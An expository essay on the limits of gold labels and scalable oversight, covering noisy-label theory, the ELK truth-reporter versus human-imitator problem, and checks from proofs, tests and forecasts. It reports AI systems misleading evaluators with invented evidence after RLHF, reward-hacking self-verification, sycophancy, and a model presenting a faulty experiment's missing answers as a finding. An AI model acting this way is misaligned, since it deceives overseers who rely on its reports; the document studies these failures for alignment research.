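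Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, show that a few verified answers can make data from mostly unreliable reviewers usable. Each of many reviewers marks r randomly chosen items as true or false. Some reviewers are reliable, and the rest may answer in any way, even in collusion. If the reliable reviewers never make mistakes, the learner can recover nearly all the labels as long as more than 1/2ʳ of the reviewers are reliable. With ten items per reviewer, just over one reliable reviewer in 1,024 is enough. The number of verified answers needed depends on r and on the accuracy wanted, but not on the number of items. However, the number of reviewers must exceed the number of items raised to the power r.

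At the threshold, the reviews may contain no information. Suppose each reviewer answers two items, a quarter of reviewers give the true pair of answers, and the rest divide equally among the three wrong pairs. Every pair is then equally common, so the verified answers give no information about any other item. Even when the reviews are informative, a few verified answers aren't enough to find rare exceptions. If the reviews establish only that fewer than r items are false, finding any false ones would require verifying a large share of all the items.

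Verified points also determine which question the learner answers. In Meister and Valiant's main example, a company has product ratings from a mixed group of customers and wants to know what students like. It hires some students to rate a few products, and the algorithm uses those ratings to extract students' preferences from the whole dataset. If the company hired pensioners instead, it could extract pensioners' preferences from the same dataset. The verified points therefore have to come from the target distribution. If they come from another group, the learner will choose the answer for that group, and the untrusted data won't reveal the error.

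Choosing the best answer on a list helps only if that answer is good. For a bell-shaped cloud of genuine points with a standard deviation of one in every direction, any list of a length polynomial in 1/α has an unavoidable error on the order of √log(1/α). Older proofs looked for a group of points that overlapped with the genuine ones, and such a group might contain only an unusual part of the genuine data. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, proved that a longer list can get within any distance ε of the true average. Its length is

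L = exp(O(log²(1/α) / ε²))

and no method can do with a much shorter one. Choosing from it takes on the order of log L / ε² verified points, again regardless of the number of dimensions.

This result mainly shows what is possible. If a quarter of the data is genuine, ε = 0.1, and the unknown constant is one, the formula gives about 10⁸³ candidates, and the method would need around 19,000 verified points. Averaging the verified points alone takes on the order of d / ε² of them in d dimensions, so in this case using the untrusted data would require fewer verified points only above roughly 200 dimensions.

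### Three requirements on the trusted subset

The gold labels must be correct. In the example with two kinds of vehicle, one P photograph with the gold label "automobile" would lead the learner to the 70% explanation, and the learner would then misclassify every photograph. More gold labels protect against occasional slips. If each of five labels has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time. Extra labels don't help when all the experts make the same mistake.

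The trusted examples must represent the target distribution. Suppose one classifier labels pickups as trucks, another labels them as automobiles, and they agree on everything else. You can't tell which is right about pickups from a thousand correct labels for heavy trucks and sedans.

Any errors that remain in the gold labels must be independent of the errors they are meant to correct. Suppose the untrusted labels for a two-class task are wrong on 10% of the photographs and the gold labels on 5%. If the two kinds of error are independent, the labels disagree on

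0.10 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 14%

of the photographs. Someone who knows the 5% can work back from this to the correct 10%. But if the experts are wrong only on photographs that the labellers also got wrong, the labels disagree on just 5%. The untrusted labels then look twice as good as they are, and half of their errors match the gold labels exactly. The gold labels are 95% accurate in both cases and may cover the same photographs.

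## The argument that tasks beyond human judgment have no trusted subset

A trusted subset has to be correct, represent the target distribution and avoid the mistakes in the untrusted labels. For tasks beyond human judgment, such as deciding whether a million lines of AI-written code are safe to run, there is an argument that no set of labels meets these requirements:

1. A method that corrects noisy labels needs gold labels from the target distribution.
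2. Gold labels come from careful human judgment.
3. On tasks beyond human judgment, even careful people make patterned mistakes, and they tend to make the same ones.
4. The examples that people can judge reliably are not a fair sample of the rest.
5. So on these tasks the correction methods have nothing to anchor them.

Without premise 4, people could collect gold labels only where their judgment is good, and use them to correct everything else.

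### Objections to the premises

Premise 1 is too strong. DivideMix and several other methods use no gold labels and still do very well on photographs. They rely on an assumption about the errors, for example that most similar-looking images have the right label, or that wrong labels are harder to fit than right ones. Both assumptions fail when labellers call every pickup an automobile. A more accurate premise would be that a method needs either gold labels or a true assumption about the errors. Such an assumption is hard to check on a task beyond human judgment.

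Premise 2 is false for many tasks. A computer can check a formal proof, and a bank eventually learns which borrowers defaulted. The argument applies only to tasks where no such check or outcome is available. Those still include the million lines of code, which may be too dangerous to run.

Premise 3 is hard to test on the tasks it describes, because showing that experts err in a pattern requires the right answers, and nobody has them. The evidence comes from tasks with known answers, where researchers weaken the judges by rushing them or replacing them with small language models. Experts with plenty of time might make fewer and more random mistakes, most of which a panel would remove, but they could still share some errors because they often learned from the same textbooks and look at the same misleading evidence. For example, if a flaw in the code arises only from the way thousands of files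 interact, every reviewer who reads one file at a time will miss it.

Published work on human feedback doesn't help much with this question. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of major papers on training language models with such feedback, most of which don't report how often their annotators agreed. Even high agreement wouldn't show that the annotators were right, because experts can make the same mistake.

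Premise 4 is nearly true by definition, because a sample of checkable examples leaves out whatever people can't check. A model trained on the checkable examples may still get the others right, which is the hope behind training on easier tasks. That depends on how the model generalises, and gold labels on the checkable examples can't show how well it does on the rest.

### When experts repeat the crowd's mistakes

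Suppose a crowd labels 1,000 items in two classes and gets 300 wrong. Experts then label the same items, repeating 200 of the crowd's mistakes and making no new ones.

| Number of items | Crowd | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| 700 | Right | Right |
| 100 | Wrong | Right |
| 200 | Wrong | Wrong |

The crowd labels differ from the expert labels in 100 cases, so the crowd's error rate appears to be 10% when it is really 30%. A perfect correction method would turn every crowd label into the expert label, and 20% of the labels would still be wrong. If the same experts also label the test, the test will show no errors.

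The test puts competing sets of answers in the wrong order, too:

| Answers | Score on the expert-labelled test | Share that is really right |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the experts' | 100% | 80% |
| The uncorrected crowd labels | 90% | 70% |
| Completely correct | 80% | 100% |

Under this test, a model that got everything right would rank last, below the labels it was supposed to improve, so anyone who used the test to choose between methods would reject that model.

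The damage comes from the overlap between the two sets of mistakes. If the experts were wrong on 20% of the items independently of the crowd, the two would disagree on 38% instead of 10%. Someone who knew the experts' error rate could therefore detect the overlap, but measuring that rate requires the right answers.

The experts might instead label only the items they can judge reliably. Say these are 600 of the 1,000 items, including the 100 on which they corrected the crowd. Every gold label is now right. The crowd's error rate is 100 in 600, or about 17%, on these items and 200 in 400, or 50%, on the rest. If errors on the remaining 400 are equally common in both classes, the crowd's labels there contain no information. But if we estimated a noise matrix from the 600 items and applied it to the other 400, we would treat those labels as about 83% reliable.

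### Truth-reporters and human-imitators

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes the same problem from the model's side. Its example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The system's predictor takes the camera's view and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People watch the predicted videos, and the system carries out actions whose videos look good to them.

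Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The video would then look fine even though the diamond was gone. To predict the video correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its internal state. Christiano and colleagues want to extract that information.

The obvious way is to add a second part, a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train it on scenes so simple that they are sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer honestly about scenes they can't follow.

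At least two kinds of reporter would perform perfectly in this training. A truth-reporter (the paper's "direct translator") finds whatever in the predictor's state represents the diamond's location and puts it into words. A human-imitator (the "human simulator") gives the answer a careful person would reach from watching the predicted video.

| Scene | Where the diamond is | Truth-reporter | Human-imitator |
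|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | In the room | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in full view | Gone | "No" | "No" |
| A thief fakes the video perfectly | Gone | "No" | "Yes" |

The two reporters give different answers only on the third scene, which people would label wrongly. On every scene that people label correctly, the reporters give the same answer and have the same loss, so more correct labels can't favour one over the other.

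In the example of vehicles P and Q, two noise matrices also fitted the recorded labels equally well, but one expert label was enough to choose between them. Here the experts are the people the human-imitator copies, so their labels can count against the truth-reporter but never against the human-imitator. If people mislabel a single training scene, the human-imitator reproduces the mistake and gets the lower loss. In the example with 1,000 items, it would match all 1,000 expert labels, while the truth-reporter would match 800.

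Better-informed labellers, perhaps with help from AI, would catch some of the fakes. But a human-imitator could then copy them, and the two reporters would still give different answers on any fake that these labellers miss.

### Which of the two is easier to learn?

If both reporters fit the labels, which one training produces depends on which is easier to learn. In *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) writes that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The best explanation of their answers therefore includes the errors. A system that learned this explanation perfectly and then acted to get the highest ratings would seek out the cases that people get wrong.

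A rough calculation shows when this should happen. Suppose training favours whichever explanation of the labels takes the fewest bits to write down. An explanation based on the truth has to list the wrong labels as exceptions. If a share p of n labels is wrong, the list takes about

n × (−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p))

bits. For 200 wrong labels in 1,000 that is about 720 bits. Suppose the mistakes also follow a rule, such as "call every pickup an automobile", and the rule takes 200 bits. Then it is cheaper to learn the truth plus the rule than the truth plus a list of exceptions. With only 10 wrong labels in 1,000, the list takes about 80 bits and the truth alone wins. But with 10,000 labels, 1% of them wrong in the same patterned way, the list takes about 800 bits and the rule wins again. Random mistakes have no such rule, so they never give the human-imitator this advantage.

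Neural networks tend to fit simple functions first. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) uses this to set out the optimistic reply. A language model has already learned much from its original training text, possibly including what a true answer is. If the feedback is nearly right, the intended behaviour may be the simplest one that fits it, and the model will treat the mistakes as noise. The paper cites experiments by Burns and colleagues in which strong models corrected some of their weak supervisors' errors. They corrected more of these errors after extra training on unlabelled text related to the task, which presumably made the right concept easier to find.

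Harris and colleagues don't think this covers every error. Flattery is a simple rule, and it reduces the loss a good deal if raters like it, so a model is likely to learn it. Truth also isn't always the concept that stands out most. Canavan and colleagues tried several methods for sorting statements from a fact-checking website by factual correctness, but nearly all the methods sorted them by political leaning instead.

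Christiano and colleagues give a separate reason why reporting the truth might be simpler than imitating a human. An imitator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while a truth-reporter needs only a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones. Their counterexample is a predictor that represents the world in a very unfamiliar way, for instance as fields or atoms where people think of solid objects. The further its concepts are from ours, the longer the dictionary gets, while the model of human reasoning stays the same length, so at some point imitation becomes simpler, even for a single type of question.

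They also considered penalising reporters that do a lot of computing, since a truth-reporter can look up what the predictor has already computed. This would fail if the training questions need only easy reasoning, because imitating a person's reasoning on them would then take little computing. They regard this counterexample as more hopeful than the others, and leave open whether a clever choice of training questions would give the truth-reporter a large enough advantage.

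In early 2022 ARC offered prizes for better ideas. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* list the main families of proposals with a counterexample to each. Here are three of them:

- **Reward answers that vary with the predictor's state.** A human-imitator gives the same answer whenever the videos are identical, and a truth-reporter doesn't. But a dishonest reporter could use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers and make up answers that vary.
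- **Penalise sudden changes of answer.** Imagine a thief who puts a screen in front of the camera a little faster on each attempt. A human-imitator changes its answer abruptly once the screen goes up between two frames. But if the predictor stores its picture of the world as sentences, adding the word "not" is a tiny change that should reverse an honest answer.
- **Reward answers that help a second AI system.** True answers should be useful for guessing what the predictor has worked out. But a reporter could hide the useful information in its wording, or in its answers to questions that people can't check.

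Each of these counterexamples describes a worst case, a predictor for which a method would fail, without showing that real predictors are like that. ARC wants a method that works whatever the predictor is like inside, though Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that simple training on easy questions would often produce an honest reporter. Their argument shows that correct labels on checkable scenes can't guarantee one.

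### Telling the model about the rater

Harris and colleagues propose a way for a model to learn from flawed feedback without adopting the flaws. During training, each prompt includes a description of the person judging the answer, including their weaknesses. After training, the prompt describes a better judge than any described in training. If the model has learned how answers depend on the judge, it may give the answers the better judge would want.

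In one experiment, a small Llama model was trained on political answers with deliberate slants, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. Before this training, an automatic grader rated 82.0% of the model's paired answers even-handed. After training without descriptions of the slant, the share fell to 49.8%. It was 64.8% when each training prompt named the slant and the final prompt asked for an unbiased answer, so the descriptions reversed a little under half of the drop.

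In a second experiment, a Qwen model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit sum was right. The reward for agreeing with a wrong answer depended on how suggestible an imaginary judge was. After training without descriptions of the judge, the model was right 51.5% of the time, about the same as before training. When it was trained with descriptions and then given a prompt describing a judge who is never swayed, it was right 73.8% of the time on average. In three of the nine training runs, the model still tended to agree with the user.

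Both experiments are small, and the researchers could describe the flaw exactly because they had built it in. Nobody knows how to describe a mistake that all experts share, so the model would have to work out for itself what a judge without that mistake would prefer.

### Training on mistaken feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to score highly on a reward model, which is itself trained to predict people's judgments. The language model can find kinds of answers that people misjudge, just as it can find kinds that an automatic grader scores wrongly.

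*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens in ordinary training, with no attempt to make the model deceptive. In one task, the model answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (word pieces) by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs for difficult coding problems. Both tasks have gold labels. People without time limits had decided the correct answers about the passages, and each coding problem came with 34 tests on average.

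The reward imitated human judgment. For the passages, one reward model was trained on ratings of similar arguments by people who were told to do their best and had no time limit. Another was trained on the general preferences of visitors to a chatbot comparison site. For programs, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because their evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests of their own. The rule's correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between evaluators and higher than the 0.49 for the full set of tests.

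They then hired 35 people to judge the answers about passages, with three minutes per answer, and 10 programming students to judge the code, with ten minutes per program. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. In the table, a false approval is a wrong answer that an evaluator accepted.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False approvals, before and after |
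|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

People approved of the answers more often, but the answers were hardly more correct. In the first row, the evaluators ended up wrong on 58.5% of questions with two possible answers, which is worse than random guessing. The models had learned to invent evidence or cherry-pick it from the passage, and to build consistent arguments for false answers. The programs were harder to read, and partly wrong ones more often passed the tests that evaluators thought of. A detector that had almost perfectly identified flaws deliberately planted in another model did no better than chance here.

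The experiment shows that a model can exploit systematic weaknesses in human judgment even if nobody intends it to. It doesn't show that careful experts would be fooled, because the evaluators were in a hurry and the models were small, with about seven billion parameters. However, the evaluators' error rate rose most with the reward model trained on unhurried ratings.

Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, studied the two usual stages of training separately. In the first stage, a model imitates example answers. In the second, it learns from comparisons between pairs of its own answers, here through direct preference optimization (DPO). They made both the examples and the comparisons unreliable, in most experiments by using a small language model to supply them to a larger one. The tasks were grade-school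 maths, database queries and following instructions safely.

In all four pairings of models and tasks, the larger model did better after the first stage than the small model it imitated, but clearly worse than it did after training on correct examples. The second stage improved it little or not at all, and sometimes made it worse. When Ye and colleagues replaced the unreliable comparisons on the maths task with perfect ones, the second stage worked again.

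They attribute this to the penalty DPO places on moving away from the original model. When the penalty was weak, the model learned to satisfy the unreliable judge and became less accurate, but a strong penalty kept it from changing enough to unlearn the mistakes from the first stage.

Their alternative uses the same comparisons to repair the examples. If the judge prefers the model's answer to the one in the training data, the model's answer replaces it, and training starts again on the repaired data. This beat DPO on all three tasks, and also beat it when hurried human workers replaced the small model as judge. The gains were modest. In the maths task with a supervisor of two billion parameters and a student of seven billion, accuracy stayed between roughly 35 and 39% over six rounds with either method. The small judges had also been trained on correct solutions, so the experiment used gold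 labels indirectly.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) gives the most direct evidence of what a few gold labels contribute. In it, a language model learned from its own verdicts on its solutions, without true answers. Accuracy first rose, then dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The model had found ways to get a "Yes" for wrong solutions, such as repeating the final answer or insisting that it was the only logical conclusion. Supplying true answers for just 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. Stopping early would also have prevented it, but knowing when to stop would have required true answers. On a task beyond human judgment, no one could supply true answers for even 1% of the prompts.

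Theoretical work predicts a failure that is harder to catch than invented evidence, because the answers look reasonable to the people who check them. In *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026), a person with some private information tries to reward the better informed of two AI systems. The uninformed system does best by giving moderate answers, because these are the most likely to fit what the person already believes. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) similarly connects preference data to a model's growing tendency to agree with its users.

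### How far people can still check AI work

In late 2026, people could still judge much of what the best models produced. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, tested models on its staff's regular work, such as designing graphics, analysing data and planning research, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of their outputs if a person had submitted them. It had already dropped the task of making a basic chart because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt.

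A month later, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on Epoch's combined benchmark index.

So premise 3 doesn't yet hold for research work of this kind, because Epoch's staff can produce gold labels for it if they spend the time. But they chose tasks that they do themselves and know well, and a full score means only that the work is as good as an employee's. A model wouldn't lose points for a mistake that every grader would also make. The argument fits better with tasks like the one Bowkis and colleagues describe, which is to estimate from many overlapping experiments whether an AI system has a hidden objective. They expect people's errors on that task to lean the same way.

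One of the failures from October shows how much the grading depends on what the grader knows. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models can do. Epoch's researchers recognised the faulty set-up because they run such experiments themselves. A grader who didn't know how such experiments go wrong could easily have accepted the finding.

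## Labels from proofs, tests, outcomes and problems with known answers

Some tasks have gold labels that don't depend on anyone judging the answer. A computer can check a formal proof or run a program on test inputs. Events show which forecasts came true. Someone who plants a bug in a program knows where it is. These labels can avoid the mistakes that expert reviewers share. But people still choose what to check, and the check may not measure what they wanted to know.

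### Proofs that a computer can check

A formal proof spells out every step, including the small ones mathematicians usually leave for readers to fill in, so a computer can check it by fixed rules. In Lean, a language for such proofs, a file states a theorem and then gives its proof. A program called the kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows from the axioms or from results it has already accepted. If the kernel works properly, a proof it accepts shows that the theorem, exactly as the file states it, follows from the axioms.

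In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge had proposed in 1991. Roughly, the conjecture is that a wave can stay extremely focused only for a short time, so at a typical moment it is far less concentrated than at its peak. Mathematicians had settled the two-dimensional case in 2019. The new proof covers every dimension and implies two other conjectures, Kakeya and Stein's restriction conjecture. OpenAI had the proof on 18 October and a complete Lean version the next day, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026).

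Few people could have judged that proof unaided, and experts can take years to check a long one. Harald Helfgott announced a proof of a conjecture about sums of three primes in 2013, and repairs eventually lengthened it to more than 500 pages. It was formally verified only in November 2026, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports. Some formal proofs are far too long for anyone to read. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) puts the length of the Lean proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which Anthropic's models produced, at 17.4 million lines, which would take 201 days without sleep to read at one line per second.

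A proof checker can also correct labels that experts have already accepted. The start-up Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a proof that fills tens of thousands of pages. According to Quanta Magazine, no human had fully understood it. While doing so, Axiom found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable.

People still have to confirm that the formal statement is the one they meant. For example, the twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. Someone might write it as "for every number N there are primes p and q, both larger than N, that differ by at most two". This version allows p and q to be the same prime, so it follows from the fact that there are infinitely many primes. Lean would accept a very short proof of this version, which would leave the actual conjecture unproved.

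Translating mathematics into formal statements sometimes introduces mistakes. In May 2026 Meta claimed to have formalised 26 mathematics textbooks, but the result was full of errors. On 6 October OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found in *On mass-produced math* that 42% came with a complete Lean certificate. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Three proofs had already been removed and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in frontier mathematics.

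Checking a statement takes much less work than checking a proof. One of the October results, on where the Riemann zeta function can be zero, has a 199-page paper and a nine-line formal statement. The statement uses the zeta function from Lean's standard library, which leaves little room for a misleading definition. For another release, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* counts twelve statements to read instead of 249 pages. But a short statement can use definitions written specially for it, which a reader also has to check.

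The software that checks proofs can also have bugs. In the Lean Zulip chat archive (2025), Joseph Myers writes that confirming that a file really contains a valid proof of the right statement is more complicated than one might hope, and that AI systems can discover bugs in the process. Such bugs matter more when a model is trained with the checker's acceptance as the reward, since a model that finds one will be rewarded for false proofs.

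Even a flawless certificate labels a result only as correct. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, a researcher in that field complains that the Lean proof gives him no understanding of the result. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, which announced the local smoothing proof, describes its manuscripts as "raw research data". The same announcement included a Lean-checked disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, an assumption about how slow certain algorithms must be. Pearl (2026) reports in *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results* that OpenAI handed the work to expert "shepherds". Two of them had helped propose the hypothesis.

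Proof checkers work for mathematics and any other question that people can state formally, including some questions about software. For example, one could try to prove that a million lines of AI-written code are safe to run. But somebody would first have to define "safe" formally, and the proof would cover only the kinds of damage included in that definition.

### Tests and experiments

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. Passing shows only that the program is correct on that input. For example, a program that identifies leap years by checking only whether the year is divisible by four passes tests on 2023, 2024, 2025 and 2028, but wrongly classifies 2100 as a leap year.

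Incomplete tests do more damage on harder tasks. Suppose the tests pass every correct program and 10% of the wrong ones. On an easy problem, where a model writes a correct program 80% of the time, 82 of 100 programs pass and two of those are wrong, so 98% of the passing programs are correct. On a hard problem, where the model succeeds 2% of the time, about 12 of 100 pass and nearly ten of those are wrong, so only 17% of the passing programs are correct.

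The wrong programs that pass are also alike in that their bugs are of a kind the testers didn't think of. Training can then make such bugs more common, as happened when Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for passing two simple tests. Its wrong programs became better at passing the tests that evaluators thought of.

Tests for AI agents have the same weakness. *UI-Mate* (2026) describes how to automatically build practice tasks for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Each task has a small program that checks the computer's state to determine whether the agent has succeeded. This program must reject the starting state and accept a reference state in which the task is complete. Suppose the instruction is to rename one file and leave the others alone. A program that checks only for the new name meets both conditions, but it also passes an agent that deleted every other file. *UI-Mate*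 therefore adds a second stage, which stress-tests the checks to see whether they capture the instruction, and repairs them.

Experiments can provide this kind of label for questions about the physical world. A laboratory can measure whether a compound kills bacteria in a dish, even if no chemist could have predicted the result. People still have to decide whether the experiment was set up properly and whether the result applies to patients. GPT-6 Astra's faulty experiment for Epoch AI also produced real measurements, but the model drew the wrong conclusion from them.

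### Forecasts that events settle

Nobody needs to judge a forecast of an election once the votes are in. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, used this to train Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters, on 5,120 yes-or-no questions about the news. The questions concerned events that had already happened, but the model saw only articles from before a cutoff date. It reasoned about each question and gave a probability p that the event would occur. Its reward was

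log p if the event occurred, and log(1 − p) if it did not.

Under this rule, forecasters maximise their expected reward by reporting the probability they believe. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% gets an average reward of −0.61, compared with −0.69 for a forecast of 50% and −0.76 for 90%. A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a forecast was good, because events with a 70% chance fail to happen 30% of the time. Over thousands of questions, though, accurate probabilities tend to get higher rewards.

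The researchers then tested the model on 293 questions that people had written for Metaculus, a forecasting website. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0), where lower is better. Training reduced the model's score from 0.247 to 0.179. A model from the same family with seven times as many parameters scored 0.211 without this training. Training also roughly halved the gap between the model's stated confidence and how often it was right.

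A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25, so the untrained model barely beat that. Some of the improvement may also come from learning how often such questions end in "yes". If only 30% do, someone who always answers 30% scores 0.21 while knowing nothing about the individual questions. Turtel and colleagues compared their model only with models that had no such training. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) used a stricter comparison, with control models trained on randomised outcomes, to separate the effect of the true labels from the effect of seeing more information.

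Other results show how much the choice of questions matters. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.190 after training on 10,000 real and 90,000 synthetic questions. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) used 2,113 questions from the betting site Polymarket to train a model to search for its own evidence. The model scored 0.254, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256, but always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. Training did make the model's stated confidence more accurate. Few easy questions remained because the researchers had removed those on which the market was already more than 90% sure either way. The market itself still scored 0.189 on the test questions, so better forecasts were possible.

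Outcomes also take time to arrive. The questions in *Future-as-Label* resolved days or weeks after they were asked, and those from Polymarket resolved after 7 to 90 days. Testing a forecaster on questions that are still open can take months or years, so researchers usually use old questions with known answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that selecting questions this way can give the answer away. Suppose someone in 2021 asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a researcher in 2025 includes the question because its answer is now known. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer can only be "no". In one published dataset, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for reasons like this.

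Keeping only settled questions also distorts the labels. Suppose there are 100 questions about whether different events will happen within ten years, and 40 of the events will happen, four each year. After two years, eight questions have an answer, all of them "yes", because a "no" can't be confirmed until the ten years are over. A model trained on those eight would learn to expect every event to happen. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could be verified by the time of the test. That removes the bias, but it also excludes all 100 of these questions for the next eight years.

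News is also a biased source of questions, because newspapers report events that happened far more often than events that, as expected, didn't. Even weak classifiers could correctly guess more than 80% of the answers to questions that one group had generated from articles.

A person or program still has to decide what happened. In *Future-as-Label*, another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, determined each outcome from later news, and the researchers discarded the questions it couldn't settle with high confidence. This filter easily keeps questions about election results, but it would often remove questions such as whether a reform improved schools.

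### Problems built backwards from the answer

Creating a problem with a known answer is often easier than finding the answer to an existing problem. A researcher can insert a bug into a program, change a figure in a financial report so that it contradicts another, or simulate data from a known cause and ask for the cause. El Mansouri and colleagues measured their grader's error rates partly by altering correct maths answers to make wrong ones.

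Researchers can also use planted errors to estimate how many errors a reviewer misses. Suppose they plant 50 bugs in a large program, and a reviewer finds 40 of them (80%), along with 24 natural bugs that were already there. If natural bugs are as easy to find as planted ones, the program had 24 / 0.8 = 30 natural bugs, and the reviewer missed six. But if the reviewer catches only 40% of natural bugs, there were 24 / 0.4 = 60, and the reviewer missed 36.

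| | Planted bugs | Natural bugs, if equally easy to find | Natural bugs, if harder to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found | 40 | 24 | 24 |
| Detection rate | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| Total | 50 | 30 | 60 |
| Missed | 10 | 6 | 36 |

The reviewer's results are identical in both cases, so we can't use them to determine whether 6 bugs remain or 36. Planting more bugs doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of how well the reviewer finds planted bugs. With 50 planted bugs, the 95% confidence interval for that detection rate is about 80 ± 11%. With 5,000, it would be 80 ± 1%.

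Natural errors are probably harder to find than planted ones. A person has to think of a bug to plant it, while the natural bugs still in a program are the ones its authors and earlier reviewers overlooked. The detector that Wen and colleagues tried could find planted flaws but not the ones that arose in ordinary training. Simulated label noise can also be too easy, since Wei and colleagues found that artificial errors harmed their networks less than human ones did.

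Planting an error in a document guarantees an error in that place, but the rest of the document may contain other errors. If a reviewer flags a line that nobody altered, someone has to find out whether it is a false alarm or a real discovery. Running the program is enough to confirm a bug that crashes it, but confirming a weak argument in a research plan takes a judge who can recognise weak arguments.

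Planting errors works best where researchers know what natural errors look like and can imitate them. Researchers can plant errors in almost any kind of document, including ones that no expert could review reliably. But the less they understand the natural errors in those documents, the less reason they have to think the planted errors are similar.

### From tasks with a check to tasks without one

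A trusted subset has to represent the target distribution, and one assembled from theorems, tested programs, short-term forecasts and planted bugs would leave out whole kinds of task. Suppose a laboratory asks an AI system which of five research programmes to fund for the next ten years. No proof or test suite can settle the question. In ten years the laboratory will know how the programme it chose turned out, but not how the other four would have turned out. People may also disagree about whether the chosen programme succeeded. Long-term advice on a career or a public policy has the same problems.

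More theorems wouldn't fill this gap. Training a model on checkable tasks could still help if the model also got better at tasks that can't be checked. This requires more than generalising from easy to hard examples of one task, because the tasks themselves are different.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, measured how far such gains carry over from mathematics to conversation. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 prompts at a time, either competition maths problems or requests from open-ended chats. The reward came either from a program that compared the final answer with the known one or from a reward model trained on human preferences. The maths column gives the percentage of problems solved, and the conversation column gives the percentage of comparisons won against a reference model, adjusted for length.

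| Training prompts | Reward | Maths | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.6 | 4.3 |
| Maths | Answer check | 79.8 | 29.9 |
| Maths | Reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 |

Training on checked maths answers greatly improved the model's conversation, though the reward depended only on the final answer. The model may partly have learned to give complete replies, since nobody had trained it for conversation before. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because imitating 5,000 written conversations lowered its score to 2.6.

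But the maths-trained model reached less than half the score of the model trained on chats with a reward model. A model of the same size, trained on 46 times as many questions with known answers from many subjects, still didn't close the gap, scoring 30.3. Training with checkable rewards seems to bring some general improvement and then stop helping, at least with the qualities this benchmark measures.

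An AI model judged the conversations, so the scores depend on its preferences. People can judge ordinary conversation well, so anyone could have noticed if the maths-trained model had become worse at it, which wouldn't be true of advice about the next ten years.

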